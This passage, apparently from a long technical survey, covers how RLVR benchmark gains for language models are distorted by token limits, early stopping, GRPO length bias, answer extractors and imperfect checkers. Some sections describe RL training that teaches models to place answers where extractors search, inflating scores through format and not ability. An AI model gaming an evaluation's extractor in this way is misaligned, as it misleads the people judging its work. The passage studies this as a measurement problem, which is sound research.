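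| Olmo-3-7B after fine-tuning | Reasoning incomplete, % | Incomplete at the limit, % |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary examples | 55.1 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K, examples with reasoning written by GPT-5-mini | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| Chemistry, ordinary examples | 41.8 | 39.8 |

In the top row, 141 of 256 outputs had incomplete reasoning, and only one of them had reached the token limit. The model ended the other 140 itself, so a higher limit would not have helped them. Before the fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B left its reasoning incomplete on one GSM8K problem and scored 96.5%. Afterwards it averaged 41.4% over two training runs. An evaluator who looked only at the stop reason would see almost no truncation and would probably attribute the low score to the model's mathematical ability. On the chemistry questions, nearly all the incomplete outputs had reached the limit, so some might have finished with more tokens.

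Twist and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may have interacted badly with the reinforcement learning in Olmo's earlier training, but they didn't test this. Their result shows that early stopping can be common, but not that RLVR causes it.

Among the fine-tuned Olmo model's GSM8K outputs with complete reasoning, 92.2% were right. Twist and colleagues see this as a sign that the model still reasons well whenever it finishes reasoning. They may be right, but the problems on which it finishes may also be easier. They also tracked a similar decline in Qwen3-8B. Of the 152 problems it solved with complete reasoning at the end, it had already solved 147 that way 400 training steps earlier. This overlap would be expected if the easy problems are the ones on which the model still finishes its reasoning.

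Accuracy can even rise while the reasoning disappears. After fine-tuning on examples with empty reasoning tags, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the chemistry questions rose from 28.9% to 54.1%, while the share of its outputs with complete reasoning fell from 73.0% to zero. Detecting this requires a program that recognises each model's tags. Twist and colleagues checked their program by hand on 100 outputs and agreed with it on all of them.

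### How reinforcement learning can lengthen wrong answers

Output length also depends on details of the training algorithm. DeepSeek-R1's training method, which compares each output with others for the same question, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, training tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} r_{i,t} .$$

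Here $G$ is the number of outputs for the question, and $L_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in output $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability before the update. The advantage $A_i$ is the reward for output $i$, standardised across the $G$ outputs. It is positive for right outputs and negative for wrong ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the output length $L_i$ introduces a bias. Suppose two wrong outputs both have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000. Apart from the common factor $1/G$, each token of the short output gets a weight of −0.002 and each token of the long one gets −0.0002. The update discourages the short wrong output ten times as strongly per token, so the model drifts towards long wrong outputs. For right outputs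 the signs are reversed, so the update encourages short ones more strongly per token.

The bias is worst for outputs that hit the limit, because they are the longest in the group and normally count as wrong. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, an advantage of −1 comes to about −0.00005 per token.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by output length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless. A model can therefore have this bias even if its developers never used GRPO.

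Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant such as the token limit. With a constant of 5,000, every token in both wrong outputs gets −0.0002. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO and tested it on five benchmarks. Outputs grew longer under both methods as rewards rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the rise in rewards had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO their length levelled off. Wrong outputs on the benchmarks were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy did not suffer. A 3B Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed similar curves.

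Liu and colleagues argue that the loss function explains part of the growth in the length of DeepSeek's models' outputs, which many people had read as a sign that the models were learning to reflect on their work. Their experiment supports this for small models, but it changed two things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function's length term. Accuracy may not depend much on Dr. GRPO's correction to the loss function. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right outputs with training on only wrong ones, and found the same pattern of results with and without the correction.

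### What training does with outputs that hit the limit

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, had the same problem with a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They noticed that very long outputs often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO barely discouraged. The model also learned too little from good long outputs. Their loss divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so each token in the group counts equally. Unlike Liu and colleagues' constant, this total varies by question, so tokens still count less in questions with long outputs than in those with short ones. DAPO has become a common choice, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses it as the default.

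Yu and colleagues also changed the reward for unfinished outputs. By default, such an output got the same reward as a wrong answer, −1, even if its reasoning was sound up to the point where it stopped. They considered this noise and began by leaving unfinished outputs out of the update altogether. Later they added a penalty that increases as an output of length $L$ approaches the limit of 20,480 tokens:

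$$R_{\text{length}}(L)=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 16{,}384\\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<L\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & L>20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

A right answer normally receives a reward of +1. If it takes 18,432 tokens, a penalty of −0.5 reduces the reward to 0.5, which is still well above the −1 for a short wrong answer. The reward therefore favors shorter answers but never favors a wrong answer over a right one.

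Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 with 32 outputs per problem. Leaving out unfinished outputs raised the score from 30% to 36%. A change that encourages more varied outputs raised it to 38%, the length penalty raised it to 41%, and the new loss raised it to 42%. Finally, discarding questions that the model always or never solved raised it to 50%.

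The one-point gain from the new loss is within the noise of the evaluation, and Yu and colleagues value the loss mainly because it made training more stable. The six-point gain from leaving out unfinished outputs is more convincing, but it could still be partly luck, because training runs can differ by several points and each step here has only one score.

These choices affect later benchmark comparisons. *DAPO*'s penalty pushes the model to finish within 16,384 tokens, and Lambert and colleagues' −10 penalty for missing end markers in *Tulu 3* also encourages finishing. If an evaluator sets a limit near the one used in training, the trained model has been trained for that limit, unlike its base model. Retesting both models with a much higher limit shows how much of the gain remains when the base model also has room to finish.

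### Useful search or waste

People disagree about the value of long outputs. Yu and colleagues argue that length gives a model room to explore and find more complex reasoning, which training then reinforces. Early in their training run, the model almost never checked or reconsidered its earlier steps, but later it did. But they don't treat length as a measure of ability. Length stalled or fell for long stretches of training, and they monitor it alongside accuracy on held-out problems to see whether a run is going wrong.

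Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* that much of the length of models' reasoning is unnecessary. They had DeepSeek's distilled 7B model attempt the 500 problems in MATH-500, then cut its reasoning short and added a sentence prompting it to answer immediately. The model kept more than 90% of its originally correct answers with the first three quarters of its reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. Some wrong answers also became right.

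Han and colleagues say the first cut barely reduces accuracy, which is a generous description. If a model gets 450 of 500 problems right and the cut loses 8% of those, it would have to correct 36 of its 50 wrong answers to make up the loss. The cut can also be made only after the model finishes an output, since until then nobody knows where the last quarter begins.

Their training results are stronger evidence of waste. They gave an extra reward only to correct outputs, with the largest share going to the shortest correct output for each question. After this training, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model wrote outputs that were 46.3% shorter on a set of olympiad problems, and its accuracy rose by 4.6%. Nearly half of the original tokens were therefore unnecessary, at least once the model had been trained to write shorter outputs.

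Both sides can be right about different problems. The model may find the answer to a routine question early and spend the rest of the output checking it, but on a hard question it may use the extra tokens to search for the answer. Verma's 197 corrected answers are a case where the limit was below what even easy problems need.

A low limit can still be a fair test. Someone who pays by the token or has to wait for the answer may want to know what a model can do in 4,096 tokens, and for them an unfinished output is a failure. The evaluator has to declare the limit and apply it to every model, and the score doesn't measure the share of problems the model could solve with a higher limit. Two models can change rank as the limit rises if one writes short solutions and the other writes longer, more thorough ones. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same limit may allow one model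 slightly more text than another.

As a compromise, an evaluator drawing on Han and colleagues' method can ask the model for its best answer when it reaches the token limit, instead of recording a zero. The score then measures what the model has worked out by that point, whether or not it has started to write up its answer.

### Which lengths to report

Verma asks for the token limit, the median and upper percentiles of output length, the share of outputs that hit the limit, and the software's conditions for stopping an output. A few more figures are needed because of the problems with early stopping and long wrong outputs.

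| Figure | Problem it exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that hit the limit | A limit that holds the score down | Misses outputs that the model ended too early |
| Share that ended normally without an answer | Early stopping | Needs a program that recognises the model's tags |
| Median length | High cost on a typical problem | Ignores rare, very long outputs |
| 95th and 99th percentiles of length | Endless loops, and outputs close to the limit | Can't go above the limit |
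| Lengths of right and wrong outputs | Growth mainly in wrong outputs | Hard problems make outputs both longer and more often wrong |
| Reasoning tokens and answer tokens | Reasoning that uses up the whole budget | Needs a visible boundary between the two |

A token limit distorts the length figures as well as the score. In Verma's run with a 256-token limit, 59.2% of outputs hit the limit, so the median length was 256. The mean of 235 tokens was also too low, since the same model averaged about 290 when it had room to finish. Once 5% of outputs hit the limit, the 95th percentile equals the limit and doesn't show how much longer those outputs would have been.

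Evaluators who split output lengths by correctness also need to report unfinished outputs separately. If a model gives 100 wrong outputs, of which 80 finish after 3,000 tokens each and 20 run to a limit of 32,768, the average wrong output has almost 9,000 tokens, although no output is close to that length. A reader who saw only the average might suspect that the model overthinks its wrong answers in general, when it actually gets stuck on a fifth of them.

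Difficulty is harder to remove, because it can create a length gap between right and wrong outputs even without any bias in training. Comparing right and wrong outputs to the same problem removes most of its influence. To look for the effect that Liu and colleagues describe, an evaluator can make that comparison before and after training and check whether the wrong outputs have lengthened more than the right ones.

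## Scoring the same outputs with a second extractor

An output can finish well within its token limit and still score zero because the extractor fails to find its answer. To measure how much this affects a benchmark score, an evaluator can store the model's outputs and run a second extractor on them. Because the model does not run again, any change in the score comes from the difference between the extractors rather than from seeds, decoding settings or token limits.

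The check takes very little compute. Lyu used about 30 hours of GPU time to generate outputs from 12 models and did everything after that on a laptop.

### Three rules for one set of outputs

Verma ran three extraction rules over one stored set of GSM8K outputs, which Qwen3-8B generated with a limit of 512 tokens. The rules differ in what they take as the answer.

| What the rule takes as the answer | Right answers | Accuracy, % |
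|---|---|---|
| The last number anywhere in the output | 1,192 | 90.37 |
| The number after the marker #### | 1,159 | 87.87 |
| A number after "answer is" or "final answer", or after a closing equals sign; failing these, the last number | 720 | 54.59 |

GSM8K's own solutions put the final answer after four hash signs, so the strict rule extracts only the number that follows them. Some outputs continued after the marker or gave their final value later, and the last-number rule credited 33 more correct answers.

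The loosest rule did worst because its cues also appear in the middle of a solution. If a line of working ends in "12 × 3 = 36" and the next line subtracts 6, a rule that takes the number after an equals sign can return 36 instead of 30. The loosest rule used the last number only when it found no cue, so it got 472 fewer right answers than the plain last-number rule.

The last-number rule can also pick the wrong number. It would take the 3 from an output that ends "so she needs 15 apples for the 3 pies". Verma did not compare the rules with hand-labelled answers, so the true accuracy of these outputs is unknown. None of the rules gives the 92.04% that Verma reports for the same model and token limit in the sweep of limits. That sweep probably used a different prompt or a fourth rule.

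### Errors that cancel in a comparison

A bad extractor does not always spoil a comparison between two models. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, give the condition. Let $H$ be the share of a model's outputs that settle on the right answer. The extractor also credits some outputs that settle on a wrong answer, a share $f$ of the total, and misses some right ones, a share $m$. The measured accuracy is then

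$$A = H + f - m .$$

Subtracting the base model's equation from the RL model's gives the error in the measured gain:

$$\Delta A-\Delta H=(f_{\text{RL}}-m_{\text{RL}})-(f_{\text{base}}-m_{\text{base}}).$$

If an extractor misses correct answers in 10% of each model's outputs and credits no wrong ones, both scores are 10 points too low, but the gain is correct. In the invented example, the extractor missed correct answers in 11.0% of the base model's outputs and 1.5% of the RL model's, so it overstated the gain by 9.5 points.

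Extraction errors are likely to differ between a base model and its RLVR-trained version, because RLVR rewards the model for putting answers where extractors search for them.

A second extractor has errors of its own, so it does not measure $H$. The difference between two extractors' scores shows only how much their errors differ. Someone has to read the outputs on which they disagree to find out which extractor is more accurate.

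### Measuring the format gain

Lyu applied this method to released models from the SimpleRL project, which trained public base models with RLVR on mathematics. The reported gain, in Lyu's terms, is the RL model's accuracy minus the base model's under an extractor copied from public code, whether or not anyone has published that figure. The fixed-extractor gain is the same difference under a program Lyu wrote, which accepts an answer stated in a box or in the text. Two further quantities follow:

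$$\text{format gain}=\text{reported gain}-\text{fixed-extractor gain},\qquad \text{format share}=\frac{\text{format gain}}{\text{reported gain}}.$$

The question about the runner's average speed comes from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The reported gain on that benchmark is 30.6 points, and the gain with a fixed extractor is 9.8 points. The difference of 20.8 points is the format gain, which makes up 68% of the reported gain.

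Lyu's extractor looks first for an option letter in a box, then for one after "the answer is" or "Answer:", then for one on a line of its own, and finally for one after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it scores the question as wrong. Lyu preferred this to guessing because guesses can favour one model. An earlier, more permissive version extracted an answer from 80.4% of one base model's outputs and 99.8% of its RL successor's. The gain was 14.2 points with that version and 3.8 with the final one.

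Five extractors gave very different gains on the same ARC-Challenge outputs.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| simple-evals, from OpenAI | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | The box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |

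Even the 9.8-point figure is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the RL model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the right letter in 43 of those 56, usually because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line ("B) 5 m/s") after a colon. The base model scored 87.0% with this extractor, against 78.4% with the fixed one. Independent readers checked 80 of the questions and found both models right 90% of the time. In this example, nearly all of the 30.6 points may be due to answer format.

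### The pooled result and its checks

The main study covers MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice tests mostly outside mathematics. Each comparison uses one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons that showed a clear gain with the public extractor and in which the fixed extractor could parse enough of both models' outputs. These came from four pairs of 7B models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractor and 4.0 with the fixed one, so the format share was 82% (95% interval, 77% to 87%).

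Selecting comparisons with a clear reported gain favours cases where the extractor missed many of the base model's answers. Across all 100 readable comparisons, the average reported gain falls to 7.5 points and the fixed-extractor gain to 1.6. The 22.5 points therefore overstate the gain measured with a typical extractor, but the format share is still 79%.

The cause is that the base models' outputs contained a box less often than the RL models' did. Among outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the RL models'. Truncation does not explain the gap, because it was wider on questions where neither model reached the limit of 2,048 tokens (34.7% against 81.9%).

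Lyu also used language models to extract answers from 2,720 of the responses. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each reported the final option in each response, without access to the answer key or the name of the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 decided the few cases they left unresolved. When the fixed extractor had found a letter, the Claude models' readings matched it 98.6% of the time. When it had found none, the Claude models often found one, and those answers were correct more often for the RL models. Based on these readings, the estimated format share was 77% (interval 70% to 85%).

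This check was inconclusive by the criteria Lyu had set in advance, because the sample was too small to show whether the difference between 77% and 82% was due to chance. The readers are all Anthropic models and could make the same mistakes, and no person has checked the responses. Still, identifying which letter a response settles on is easy, and the main finding holds with the readers' figure.

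As expected, the base models boxed more of their answers when the prompt included an instruction to box the letter, and the format share was lower (79%, compared with 86% without the instruction).

In a pilot with different instructions, the format share for one of the same pairs on MMLU was only 31%. Under that prompt, 45% of the base model's outputs had no readable answer, compared with 24% of the RL model's. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from the RL model giving a readable answer more often, which the format share doesn't count. The pilot allowed only 1,024 tokens, so some of the outputs without a readable answer may have been cut off before stating one.

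### How far the 82% reaches

The 82% figure mostly describes box-only extractors applied to Qwen models. The three pairs from two Qwen base models account for 98.5% of the total reported gain. The two box-only extractors, which Lyu notes run the same algorithm, account for 89% of that gain. The format share was 56% in the comparisons that used Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also reads letters in the text.

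Lyu also used these extractors on multiple-choice tests that their developers had not intended them for, so the 82% does not apply to any published gain. The risk is still common, since 13 of the 17 multiple-choice results outside mathematics and code that Lyu found in 18 model releases relied on reading answers from generated text.

Lyu got a very different result with a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and the model that the DAPO team trained from it. The format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. Lyu had declared before the test that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7B and below.

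That number is less informative than it looks, because a format share near zero is reassuring only if the extractor could read both models' outputs. Most of the gain came from the prompt that did not ask for a boxed answer. On that prompt, the MATH extractor could read at most 3% of the base model's outputs and 12 to 19% of the RL model's. The gains were 9.8 to 12.2 points with the MATH extractor and 10.4 to 12.8 with the fixed extractor, which could read most of the outputs. The gains were similar only by coincidence, since the MATH extractor missed most of the answers.

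The evidence is better with the prompt that did ask for a box. The 32B base model boxed 99.2% of its answers, and the gain was 6.4 points with the public extractors and 5.8 with the fixed extractor. So this RL model did improve on questions outside mathematics. One pair is not enough to tell whether the difference from the 7B models is due to size, the training recipe or the base model.

RL can also make a model's answers harder for the fixed extractor to read. In a pilot with a Llama 8B pair on 100 questions, accuracy scored with the fixed extractor fell 19 points after RL, because the extractor could read 80 of the base model's answers but only 53 of the RL model's. Among the answers it could read, accuracy was 73.8% before RL and 75.5% after.

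### Mathematics benchmarks

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found almost no format gain with box-only extractors. For both base and RL models, at least 96% of the outputs with a readable answer contained a box. Averaged over eight comparisons, the gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. For these models, the common worry about boxed answers in mathematics is unfounded.

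Measured gains there were smaller with more lenient extractors. Three came out between 21% and 27% below the fixed extractor: two that take the last number in an output, and Qwen2.5-Math's, which does so when it finds no other cue. A lenient extractor is therefore not necessarily safer.

Scores on mathematical benchmarks can still depend on the extractor, though. Chang and colleagues trained four small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K with a reward that required the four-hash marker. Their strict extractor accepts only a number after that marker, while their lenient one falls back on the last number in the output. They also scored every output with Math-Verify, a software library that parses mathematical answers.

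| GSM8K | Strict accuracy before RL, % | Strict accuracy after RL, % | Strict gain, points | Lenient gain, points | Math-Verify gain, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 (1.4 to 6.4) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 | 4.1 (1.6 to 6.6) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 (1.8 to 5.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 (−1.2 to 1.3) |

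Qwen2.5-1.5B improved by 4 or 5 points over 100 training steps under the other two readings, whereas a reader of the strict scores would think it had learned grade-school mathematics. Before training, rewording the prompt alone raised its strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%. In three settings, Chang and colleagues also had people judge which final answer each response gave, and the gain in correct answers was again smaller than the strict gain.

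These results are consistent with Lyu's. The Qwen models in Lyu's study already boxed their answers to mathematics problems, so RL could improve their formatting very little. Chang and colleagues used a marker that small models often left out. The size of the format gain depends on how often the base model already writes its answers in the format the extractor reads.

### Format first, answers later

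The balance between format and answers can change during training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at several points in its training. Strict accuracy required the right answer inside the trained wrapper, lenient accuracy counted right answers with or without the wrapper, and the tag rate was the share of outputs that contained the wrapper.

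A short run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the tag rate from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. After training restarted from the apparent plateau and ran for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, and the tag rate reached 98.3%. By then the wrapper no longer lowered the model's score, and the rise in lenient accuracy showed that the answers themselves had improved.

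All of these percentages are multiples of 1/120, so the test probably had 120 problems. The 10.8-point gain under lenient scoring would then be 13 problems, which suggests a real improvement but is too few to establish one. From the short run alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that RL had taught mostly format. Reporting only the final strict score would greatly overstate how much mathematics RL taught.

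Du and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found that RL had mainly strengthened features connected with layout, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. When they added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity, without changing its weights, they reproduced the short run's whole gain in strict accuracy, which rose from 5.0% to 19.2%. The tag rate rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, and lenient accuracy again changed only modestly.

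### Rankings and baselines

A second extractor can also change how training methods rank. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with combinations of them. Their strict extractor reads only the text between two solution tags, while their flexible one falls back on a number from elsewhere in the output.

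Flexible scoring raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 points for the five combinations with five or more of the new rewards and a full-length training run. The best of these rose from 66.0% to 67.3%. The combination with three of the new rewards rose by 9.2 points, from 58.5% to 67.7%. Ahmadi and colleagues found this three-reward model significantly worse than all five others under strict scoring, but under flexible scoring it is level with the best of them.

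Counting missing tags would not have predicted this. The published recall figures imply that about 18.6% of the three-reward model's outputs had no readable answer between the tags, and the flexible extractor found the right number in about half of them. For the best larger combination, 8.0% of outputs had no readable answer, and the flexible extractor found the right number in only about a sixth of them, presumably because most of the others didn't contain it. Some of the matches may also be due to chance, since the flexible extractor can accept a number that the model never gave as its answer.

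The same problem affects the baselines that papers quote. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, which reported improvements even with random rewards. In most of them, the base model's score was well below its score in the official Qwen release or other standardised evaluations. In several cases the base model, when properly evaluated, scored higher than the trained model. They argue that better prompts, parsing and sampling settings could have produced the claimed improvements without training.

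This evidence is broader than a rescoring of stored outputs but harder to interpret. An official score comes from a different run, perhaps with worked examples in the prompt, so the gap reflects the extractor and any other differences between the runs. Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their individual outputs, which would let others separate these causes. According to Lyu, two of the papers they criticise had already examined format and found that rewarding format alone recovers half or more of the gain.

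Lyu's figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after RL show how a weak baseline can arise. The SimpleRL-Zoo developers published MMLU scores for both models, and Lyu tested both, prompting them to box their answers.

| MMLU accuracy, % | Base model | RL model | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu's outputs, box-only extractor | 24.0 | 55.8 | 31.8 |
| Published by the developers | 38.0 | 56.6 | 18.6 |
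| Lyu's outputs, fixed extractor | 53.6 | 57.4 | 3.8 |

The RL model's score hardly varies, while the base model's more than doubles from the top row to the bottom. The developers used a different prompt and sampled with more randomness, so we can't tell from the table how much of their 18.6 points is due to format. Even the 3.8-point figure is uncertain, because scoring Lyu's outputs with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor gives a loss of 12.2 points.

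An evaluator can catch a weak baseline early by recording the extraction rate, the share of outputs in which the extractor finds any answer. On Qwen2.5-7B's outputs for the three multiple-choice tests, the MATH extractor found an answer 29% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math's extractor 88%. Lyu recommends publishing the rate for the base model, which can be measured before any RL training. Verma would also publish the exact extraction rule, how it treats outputs with several candidate answers or none, and a check against hand-labelled outputs.

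### Format as a skill of its own

There is a good argument for strict scoring. Software that reads only boxed answers cannot use an answer written elsewhere, so a model that has learned to follow the requested format is more useful. A lenient extractor hides that improvement.

The argument holds only if the prompt specified the format. Lyu's plain prompt did not tell Qwen2.5-7B or its trained successor to use a box, yet the gain on MMLU was 44.8 points with the box-only extractor, compared with 3.0 with the fixed extractor. The trained model boxed its answers by default, so the 44.8 points cannot measure instruction following. Conversely, the RL models scored exactly 0% in 14 of 25 readable comparisons with the simple-evals extractor, which looks for an "Answer:" line that neither prompt requested.

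Training a model to use one answer format can make it less likely to follow a request for another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a reward for boxed answers, using five training seeds, and then asked for the answer after the four-hash marker instead. Before training, 95% of the model's responses contained an answer after the marker. After training, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of the runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Nearly all the responses without a marker had a box. Two paraphrases of the request gave the same pattern on 300 problems.

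Training with the marker did no comparable damage. Those models still gave a boxed answer in at least 99.5% of responses when asked, perhaps because boxing was already their default. The loss is therefore not inevitable, and four bad runs of one 7B model are too few to establish how common it is. But they do show that a model's strict score can rise while it gets worse at following instructions, which an evaluator who tests only the trained format would miss.

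Which score to report depends on the claim.

| Claim | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Training improved the model's mathematics | Accuracy with an extractor that accepts an answer wherever the output states it |
| The model works with software that reads boxes | Strict accuracy, with a prompt that asks for a box |
| The model follows formatting requests | Share of outputs in the requested format, right or wrong, over several formats including some not used in training |

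An evaluation of mathematical ability should report format errors separately from accuracy, because adding one sentence to the prompt may fix them. Strict accuracy is the right main figure for a product that passes the model's answers to a parser, since the product can't use an answer the parser can't read. A separate format compliance score still helps the product's developer decide whether to work on the prompt or the model.

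An extractor can also be too lenient. If a response says "the answer is 12" and later "so the answer is 15", the second answer is either a correction or a hedge, and an extractor that accepted any match would mark the response correct whether the reference answer was 12 or 15. Lyu's extractor takes the last answer of the first kind it finds, and Lyu's readers were instructed to report no answer if a response committed to more than one option. Chang and colleagues left conflicting cases unresolved and calculated how much they could change the result.

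## Testing the checker and the answer key

A score can be wrong even when the extractor returns the model's final answer correctly. The checker may not treat 12/36 as equal to 1/3, or the key may contain a mistake. An evaluator can look for both faults without running a model, by giving the checker answers already known to be right or wrong and by solving the problems again to check the key.

### How checker errors change a score

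Let $p$ be the true share of outputs with a right final answer. The false-negative rate $m$ is the share of right answers that the checker rejects, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. (In the formula for extractors, the same letters stood for shares of all outputs.) Right answers add $(1-m)p$ to the reported accuracy $r$ and wrong answers add $f(1-p)$, so

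$$r=(1-m)\,p+f\,(1-p)=f+(1-f-m)\,p .$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same relation to the rewards that a checker gives during training.

If grading error rates are the same for two models, the added term $f$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by $1-f-m$. With $f=0.02$ and $m=0.10$, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8.8. The better model still scores higher as long as $f+m$ is below 1.

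Checker errors distort a comparison more when their rates differ between models. Suppose a base model and an RL model both answer 60% of the problems correctly, and the checker accepts no wrong answers but rejects 20% of the base model's right answers and 5% of the RL model's. The reported scores are 48% and 57%, a 9-point gain even though true accuracy is the same. Unequal rates can also hide a real gain. If true accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while $m$, the share of right answers rejected, rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the reported score falls from 57% to 56%.

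RLVR is likely to lower $m$, as with extraction errors. For example, a checker that wrongly rejects unreduced fractions rewards a model for reducing them, and it doesn't make this error on a model that always reduces its fractions.

False positives raise the scores of weak models most, because weak models give more wrong answers for the checker to accept. With $f=0.10$ and $m=0$, a model with a true accuracy of 10% scores 19%, while a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 91%.

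### Answers whose status is known in advance

The simplest test is to give the checker the answers in the key and see whether it accepts them. According to a guide from the software company Hugging Face, one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers because it could not parse the formulas in the rest. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) extends this test to find which forms of answer cause such failures.

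Xin rewrote each reference answer in ways that cannot change its value, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. If a checker rejects such a rewrite, that is a false negative, and nobody has to judge the case. Xin also made rewrites that do change the value, such as adding 1 to a number, and a checker that accepts one of these has made a false positive. The test used 43 kinds of rewrite on 4,990 answers. Most came from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection, and Xin created 2,000 more because sets and intervals were too rare in the existing data.

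Xin's acceptance rates count only the forms each checker is meant to handle, because a checker that isn't meant to read sets is not defective if it rejects them. These rates, in the left column below, run from 53.8% to 95.2%. They cover different rewrites, with 22,953 for the lowest-scoring checker and 28,570 for the highest. Xin also published rejection rates for the excluded forms. Adding those forms back gives the right column, where all four checkers are scored on the same 31,266 rewrites.

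| Checker | Accepted, forms it claims to handle, % | Accepted, all rewrites, % |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek's earlier mathematics model | 95.2 | 87 |
| Cascade: exact text, then numerical value, then symbolic algebra | 87.3 | 87 |
| Math-Verify, default setting for formulas in LaTeX | 79.9 | 80 |
| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8 | 42 |

On equal terms, two of the checkers tie and Math-Verify's plain setting falls further behind. The plain setting isn't designed to read LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. The two Math-Verify settings gave different results on 49.9% of the rewrites, so readers can't tell how a paper scored its answers from the library's name alone.

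The checkers also fail in different ways. The text comparison rejected a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals because it compares characters instead of values. The cascade never rejected a correct answer it could parse, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, including every set and every unreduced fraction. If the evaluation counts a missing verdict as zero, the model loses the same point either way, but fixing the cascade requires a better parser, while fixing the text comparison requires a better test of equality.

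Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of Math-Verify's failures in its default setting. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that most of the errors come from untidy text handling and would be easy to fix.

That is a fair description of the full-stop problem, but the 93% depends heavily on the design of the test. Half of the 31,266 rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, so this category would account for half the failures even if the checker failed equally often on everything. The default setting rejected sets about as often (37.5%) as it rejected changes of whitespace and punctuation (37.2%). Xin also points out that models don't produce these forms in the same proportions, so a real evaluation would not lose 20% of its right answers. In many real outputs, the full stop comes after the closing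 brace of the box and is easy to leave out.

The false positives were rarer and more regular. Three of the checkers rejected every answer that was off by one. The cascade allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000, so it rejected these answers when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted them from 10,000 upwards. Xin's overall rate for this error, 16%, therefore depends only on how many large numbers were in the test.

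AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so this fault can't affect an AIME score, but it could badly distort other scores. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) collects 181 competition problems that small open models often fail to solve even in 1,024 attempts. The answer to one of them, the numerator of a probability, is 1,000,000,000,004. A solver who wrongly treats the twelve events as independent gets 1,000,000,000,000. The cascade would accept that answer and every other whole number within 100 million of the right one.

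### Rule-based checkers on real outputs

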